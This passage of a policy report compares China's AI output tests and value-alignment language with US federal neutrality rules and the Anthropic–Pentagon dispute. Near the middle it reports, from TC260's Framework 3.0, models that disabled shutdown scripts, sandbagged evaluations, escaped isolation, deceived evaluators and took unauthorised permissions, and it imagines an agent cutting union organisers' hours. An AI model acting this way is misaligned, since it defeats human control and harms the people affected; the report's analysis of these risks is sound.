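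This pair of limits is good test design, and anyone measuring an AI system's refusals could use it. For example, a tester of the warehouse agent could mix orders to dismiss union organisers with ordinary questions about the rota.

One weakness of the test is that it counts every failure equally, so a model can fail one risk completely and still pass. If a bank of 2,000 questions has the minimum of 50 on each kind of discrimination, a sample of 1,000 will include about 25 on each. If the homework helper gave a prejudiced answer to every question about gender, age and health but made no other mistakes, it would still pass with about 92.5%. The refusal test has the same weakness. Each risk in the first two groups needs only 20 of the 500 questions in the refusal bank, or about 12 in a sample of 300, so a model that wrote calls for revolution on request could in theory score 96%. No company would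 rely on this, because the measures of 2023 prohibit such content whatever the model's score.

Companies can also write their own questions. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training and then testing it again. If a company trained and tested the model on the same questions, the test would partly measure the model's memory. The appendix reduces this problem by having companies update the banks at least once a month.

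A pupil might also ask why so many people starved during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise the country quickly. The helper should answer, because the question is about history and is not obviously extreme. But a frank answer about Mao's responsibility might count as harming the national image, so the company's safest course is to train the helper to give the official account. The limit on refusals therefore probably makes Chinese models more informative about most subjects, but on a few it replaces refusals with approved answers, which a pupil is less likely to notice.

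### What independent tests have found

Researchers outside China have measured both refusals and approved answers. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot each refused roughly a third of the questions, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and less accurate.

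Pan and Xu found that all the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language mattered less than where the model came from. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on less sensitive questions. These results suggest that companies restrict political answers on purpose, and that the refusals do not come only from training on Chinese text that is already censored. The results do not show how much of this restriction is due to TC260's test, since companies had many reasons to be careful before it existed.

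The figures depend heavily on the questions. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 refused about 85% of 1,360 prompts from the American security firm Promptfoo on topics the firm expected to be sensitive. Neither result means that the models would break the 5% limit, because many of these prompts would belong in the bank of questions that a Chinese model is supposed to refuse.

Counting refusals also misses answers that repeat the official account, like the one the pupil gets about the famine. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation looked for such answers in September 2025 and reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as American models did. The center is an American government agency and so not a neutral judge of a Chinese competitor, but its result agrees with Pan and Xu's finding on accuracy. All these tests used models that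 are now old, and most of the tests were done before GB/T 45654 took effect.

### Loss of control enters the safety frameworks

Under the 2024 requirements, providers were to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. This was the only passage about what models might do rather than what they say. The 2025 requirements omit it, although they test what models say in more detail.

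The subject of losing control of AI moved to another series of TC260 documents. None of the four principles in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) is about losing control. The framework mentions AI that seeks power and tries to seize control from humans only as a future possibility, at the end of a list of ethical risks.

Version 2.0 of the framework, released in September 2025, added a fifth principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, report that it also added an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. Under the first, which concerns loss of control, people should keep "the final decision-making authority" at critical stages. For extreme situations, the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control", which resemble the stop button in the EU's AI Act. It also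 proposes grading risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and on what scale.

In *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, Jiang (2025) says the appendix requires both ultimate human control and value alignment. According to Sheehan and Singer, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes. Hong is also listed as a drafter of the 2024 requirements, so this is partly an insider's view.

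The third version followed on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer treats loss of control as only a future risk. It describes reports of models that disabled a shutdown script and kept working, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being evaluated, or broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. It adds a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, and warns that AI is beginning to improve itself in ways people may not be able to predict or control.

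### What "value alignment" means in the framework

The third version refers to alignment in several places, and the meaning shifts between them.

- **Value alignment** comes up under training data. False or biased material, TC260 warns, affects the alignment of a model's values, which makes its output less accurate and less credible and may even lead it to produce illegal information.
- **Safety alignment** comes up under unreliable safeguards. If developers do too little of it in training, the model does not properly internalise the safety rules.
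- **Behaviour that departs from expectations** covers models that acquire permissions nobody gave them, deceive evaluators, hide what they can do or refuse a user's instructions. This is close to what other governments call misalignment with human intent, but TC260 does not use the word "alignment" for it here.

In the first of these passages, a model has well-aligned values if its output is accurate, credible and legal, which closely matches the output test. For the homework helper, producing legal output includes not mocking Qiu Shaoyun.

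Chinese officials use a broader meaning abroad. Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy foreign minister, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that AI should be aligned with the shared values of humanity, as the newsletter AI Safety in China reported. Scholars use the broader meaning too. Sun and Wang, in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, define value alignment as the use of technical means to keep AI consistent with human values. They also criticise it, because they fear that people may gradually adopt the machine's values instead. Their concern is machines gaining influence over people, but a state could influence pupils in the same way through a chatbot aligned with its own values.

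Human-like chatbots make this more pressing, since people may trust them as friends. Version 3.0 warns that robots designed to resemble people can lead to emotional dependence and manipulation. The Cyberspace Administration had already published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. Under the draft, a person must take over the conversation if a user talks of suicide, and the service must remind users to take a break after two hours. The draft also repeats the duty to uphold the core socialist values, so a chatbot would be complying both when it talks a lonely teenager out of self-harm and when it steers her away from a political question.

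### Value alignment or content control?

Chinese officials can reasonably argue that their test is a more serious form of value alignment than most guidelines achieve. The standard specifies all three things at issue in this subject, namely what must be aligned (the output of a public service), what it must be aligned with (a list of 31 prohibitions plus a duty to answer everything else), and how to check it (anyone with the question banks can do so). The EU's Code of Practice names misalignment with human values but lets each company decide how much is acceptable. Most of the Chinese list would also be uncontroversial elsewhere. Only about three of the 31 prohibitions mainly protect the state, and the rest cover harms such as racism, defamation and breach of privacy.

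Those three risks are important despite their small number. Sheehan and Singer conclude that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy and discrimination in a supporting role. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* similarly interprets the standards as a response to the leadership's fear that AI will produce content the Party finds objectionable. The standard also requires services to announce that they will suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy information, and to carry out those suspensions. Such suspensions might be needed to control what people discuss, but aligning a model does not require them.

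The standard also falls short of the fair process for choosing principles that Gabriel asks for. Dozens of companies, universities and state bodies helped to draft it, but a citizen would struggle to campaign for removing "harming the national image" from the list, since the campaign might itself fall under the first group. Even a government with good values can still need critics to tell it when it is wrong. American officials now require neutrality from the models they buy, but they at least have to defend their definition of it against newspapers and courts.

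Every developer restricts political answers to some extent, and a published list of restrictions is better than a private one. A Chinese company knows roughly what the state expects, while users of many Western models have to guess why a request failed. But publication doesn't make a rule fair, and CSET reports that China's standards body has recently become less open, often delaying publication. CSET also doubts how far companies will follow the standards while racing to release new models.

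The political part of the test seems best described as content control, and the part on discrimination and other people's rights as a limited form of value alignment, because the test checks only what a model says, not the goals it pursues. If the company in Hangzhou also sold the warehouse agent, the agent could answer all 2,000 questions correctly and then cut the union organisers' hours to reduce disruption. The safety frameworks address agents that break rules to complete a task, but they are guidance, and the filing test would not detect the problem.

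## United States policy, from rights and safety to required neutrality, 2020 to 2026

The United States government also sets conditions on the output of AI models, but only for models its agencies buy. Between 2020 and 2023 it mainly asked that AI be safe and respect civil rights. Since 2025 it has also asked for political neutrality.

In February 2020, the Defense Department adopted five principles for AI in both combat and office work. *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* lists them as responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Military staff remain responsible for AI and exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Systems have defined uses, and the department tests them within those uses. It must also be able to switch off a system that shows unintended behaviour. Under "equitable", the department promises to minimise *unintended* bias, which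 would not cover software that deliberately treats young men as more likely to be combatants.

The department now keeps this announcement in a historical collection, but there is no sign that it has formally withdrawn the principles.

### From a blueprint to binding rules

In October 2022 the White House published five principles for the public. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) describes its aim as systems "aligned with democratic values" that protect civil rights and privacy. Suppose a woman applies for a disability benefit and the agency's software marks her claim as probable fraud. Under the Blueprint, she could expect that:

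- someone tested the software before the agency used it, and found it safe and effective;
- it does not flag people more often because of their race, sex or disability, unless there is a justification;
- it uses only the data about her that it needs;
- she learns that software was involved, and why it flagged her;
- a person reconsiders her case quickly and, where appropriate, she can choose a person instead of the software.

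The Blueprint had no legal force of its own, and its disclaimer states that it is not government policy. A year later President Biden gave parts of it legal force. In his executive order of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he told the White House Office of Management and Budget to write minimum rules for agencies, drawing on the Blueprint and on NIST's risk framework. The order also had special provisions for the most capable models, and one of the dangers that brought a model under them was the ability to evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

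The budget office issued its rules in March 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and the budget office replaced the rules in April 2025. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared the two versions. For the woman with the disability claim, the main changes are these:

| What she might want | Rules of 2024 | Rules of 2025 |
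|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Checks for discrimination | Continuing checks aimed specifically at discrimination | Periodic human review, where feasible, for harm that may include breaches of civil rights law |
| Notice that AI counted against her | Required | Dropped |
| The option of a human decision instead | Required | Dropped |
| An appeal | Required where practicable | Required |

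Under both versions, an agency must stop using a system that does not meet the minimum practices unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Friedler and Selbst were more struck by this continuity than by the cuts. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and so has some reason to find that its influence survived, but anyone can check the comparison against the texts. They also warn that because the new version is a third shorter, it is hard to tell whether a cut changes policy or only shortens the text. The loss of notice does seem to matter, because someone who doesn't know that software flagged their claim is unlikely to appeal.

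In December 2020, near the end of his first term, Trump issued an order setting nine principles for civilian agencies, among them that AI should be accurate, understandable and "respectful of our Nation's values". Neither he nor Biden has rescinded it. As of December 2026, the 2020 order and the 2025 rules are in force. Biden's order and the 2024 rules no longer apply, and the Blueprint has never had legal force.

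### Two principles for the models agencies buy

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed another that called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", as the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows. Executive Order 14319 followed on 23 July 2025. Under it, agencies may buy only language models that developers built in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles", which the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) gives in full:

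1. **Truth-seeking.** Models answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
2. **Ideological neutrality.** Models are nonpartisan tools that do not slant answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers do not intentionally build in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

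The order gives examples of what it is meant to prevent. One model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings when asked for pictures of them. Another responded that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear war. These are real faults, and the first is a plain factual error that a tester of any political view could catch.

Biden's order had stated that AI "reflects the principles of the people who build it". Trump's order also rests on the premise that developers put values into models, which most of the guidelines before 2023 had hardly considered. The two presidents disagreed about which values cause harm.

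The White House published its AI Action Plan on the same day as the second order. TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* reports that the new orders were meant to complement the plan. The plan directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its risk framework. It also supports the technical side of alignment by recommending investment in research on interpreting and controlling AI systems. But the edits to NIST's framework are an odd way to pursue neutrality. A company that follows the framework could still look for false or discriminatory output, but the government would have decided in advance that terms like "misinformation" and "DEI" are political.

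### What a vendor hands over

The budget office turned the two principles into contract terms in December 2025. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), every agency that buys a language model must ask the vendor for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and some test scores;
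- guides for users;
- a way for users to complain about answers that break the principles.

An agency can ask for more if it thinks the use calls for it, as it might for a public-facing chatbot. The optional items include the developer's hidden instructions to the model, any bias test results, and any changes made to comply with a government "other than the U.S. Federal Government". That last item would cover changes made to satisfy the EU's AI Act or China's output tests, and presumably those made for a Colorado law.

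None of the four compulsory items has to include a measurement of political slant, and the budget office sets no minimum score for models. The agency reads what it receives and decides whether the model complies. If users report biased answers and the vendor refuses to correct them, the agency can end the contract, and under the order it can charge the vendor the cost of removing the model. The requirements were deliberately light, because the order had told the budget office to avoid over-prescription and to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by being open about a model's ideological judgments. A developer could therefore build in a political view and still comply if it disclosed that view. This is a sensible rule about honesty towards customers, but it demands much less than neutrality.

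The requirements do not apply to national security systems, although the budget office encourages agencies to follow them for those systems where practicable. The requirements expire in December 2027 unless the office extends them.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. The Department of Energy (2026) did so in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, put the principles into a draft contract clause in March and revised it over the summer. The revised draft required contractors to ensure that their models were "developed and monitored" in line with the principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations asked GSA to remove the requirement because it was ill-defined. The principles also worried some of the firms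 that would have to follow them. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reported objections from a group that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir.

GSA issued the clause anyway at the start of October, ahead of formal rulemaking, and it took effect on 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). Later that month, the Pentagon sent its buyers its own guidance on the two principles, as Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. No agency is yet publicly known to have ended a contract because a model was biased.

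### How slanted are the models?

Some evidence supports the complaint behind the order. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge which way 24 models leaned in their answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Democrats saw this too, though less strongly than Republicans, so the result does not come only from conservatives who dislike the technology industry. The perceived slant shrank when the researchers told the models to be neutral.

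Two developers published their own measurements that autumn. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI grader scored the answers for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests that differed only in their politics, such as requests for essays for and against the same policy. An AI grader compared the two replies to each pair for depth, engagement and quality.

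| Measurement | What counts as slant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Westwood and colleagues | Readers think an answer leans one way | Nearly all models lean left; OpenAI's lean most and Google's least |
| OpenAI | An answer has one of five faults | About 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models; signs of bias in under 0.01% of real answers |
| Anthropic | The two sides get unequal help | Even treatment in 97% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 |

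Both companies were evaluating their own products, so some caution is warranted, although Anthropic released its method and ranked two competitors above its own model. All the models in the table are now out of date, so the methods are of more lasting interest than the scores.

The methods can also give different results for the same company. Readers in the first study placed xAI's models among the most left-leaning, while a later xAI model scored as almost perfectly even-handed on Anthropic's test. The two tests covered different versions and also measured different things. A model can write equally good essays for and against a higher minimum wage but still mention poverty before small businesses when someone asks a general question about the minimum wage.

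An answer's perceived slant also depends on who reads it. Suppose each reader scores an answer −1 for left, 0 for neutral and +1 for right, and that Democrats give it an average of 0 and Republicans an average of −0.5. The same answer would average −0.25 with a panel split equally between the two parties, −0.35 with one that is 70% Republican, and −0.15 with one that is 70% Democratic.

### Can neutrality be a specification?

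Consider an official at the Department of Labor who asks a model three questions.

The first question is whether human activity has caused most of the warming since 1950. The evidence supports answering yes, and truth-seeking requires the model to do so. Many Republicans will see that answer as Democratic. If neutrality means treating the parties' positions alike, the two principles conflict here, and the facts presumably have to take priority.

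The second is whether recruiters have unconscious bias. This is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is messy. People's scores on tests of unconscious association are easy to collect but predict their behaviour poorly, and a truthful answer would include that. But Executive Order 14319 calls DEI a dogma and counts incorporating the concept of "unconscious bias" into AI as DEI. A cautious vendor might therefore train its model to avoid the subject, which would make the model less truthful. The budget office seems to have noticed this problem, since it quotes the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", but the order itself has not changed.

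The third question is whether Congress should raise the minimum wage. No fact settles this, and the model needs a default response. It could refuse, which assumes that political help is too dangerous to give. It could set out the two parties' views, which leaves out everyone who agrees with neither. It could report what economists think, which gives experts more authority than voters, or it could recommend whatever most Americans favour. According to Gallup, 27% of Americans supported legal recognition of same-sex marriages in 1996 and more than two-thirds do now, so a model that stuck to the middle of public opinion would have reversed its position without any new information about marriage.

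Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no AI system can be fully neutral, since every choice of data, training and wording favours something. They still consider neutrality a useful aim. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat it as a matter of degree and describe ways to get closer to it, such as presenting several reasonable views, disclosing a model's leanings, and keeping a variety of models available so that no single slant dominates.

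This reply seems right, and Anthropic's pairs show that part of the aim is measurable. But a test of even treatment isn't enough on its own. A model that refused every political request would score 100%, so a buyer also has to limit refusals, as China's standard does. A model that wrote equally persuasive essays for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would also be even-handed, but it would endanger the public.

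A workable specification might include a published list of contested questions on which the model must give both sides equal help in at least 95% of pairs, refuse no more than 5%, and volunteer no opinion. On everything else, the model would follow the evidence, and testers would check its accuracy. A vendor could build to that specification and an agency could enforce it, but the political argument would then be about what belongs on the list. Someone would have to decide that the minimum wage belongs on it and the cause of global warming does not, and a new administration could quickly add or remove items. The budget office has published no such list, so each agency must decide for itself what counts as contested.

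### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the government and Anthropic fought over how the military could use the company's model Claude, a separate issue from the neutrality of what a model says. Anthropic, which supplied Claude to the Defense Department, wanted assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that after Anthropic refused to give in, the government ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. The department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal label for suppliers who could expose government systems to sabotage.

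The government has a serious argument. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change what is lawful, but neither can remove a software company's management. An army also can't rely on a tool whose maker may object halfway through an operation. Anthropic could answer that a developer knows better than a customer where its model is unreliable, and that "lawful" is a weak limit where the law predates software that can read a whole population's messages. The department's 2020 principles are close to the company's position on weapons, since they require people to exercise judgment over AI. The dispute was over whether the department would enforce that limit on itself or Anthropic would enforce it by contract.

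A buyer who dislikes a seller's terms can usually go elsewhere, but the designation also punished the seller. Courts have disagreed about whether such designations were lawful. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

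The same issue nearly arose at civilian agencies. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), GSA's draft clause of March 2026 would have given them a licence to use a vendor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose", whatever the vendor's commercial terms. EPIC reports that the draft would also have required systems to produce output for all lawful purposes, but that GSA removed this provision in the summer. If it had stayed, an AI's maker would have breached its contract if the model refused an official's lawful but harmful request, even for reasons unrelated to party politics.
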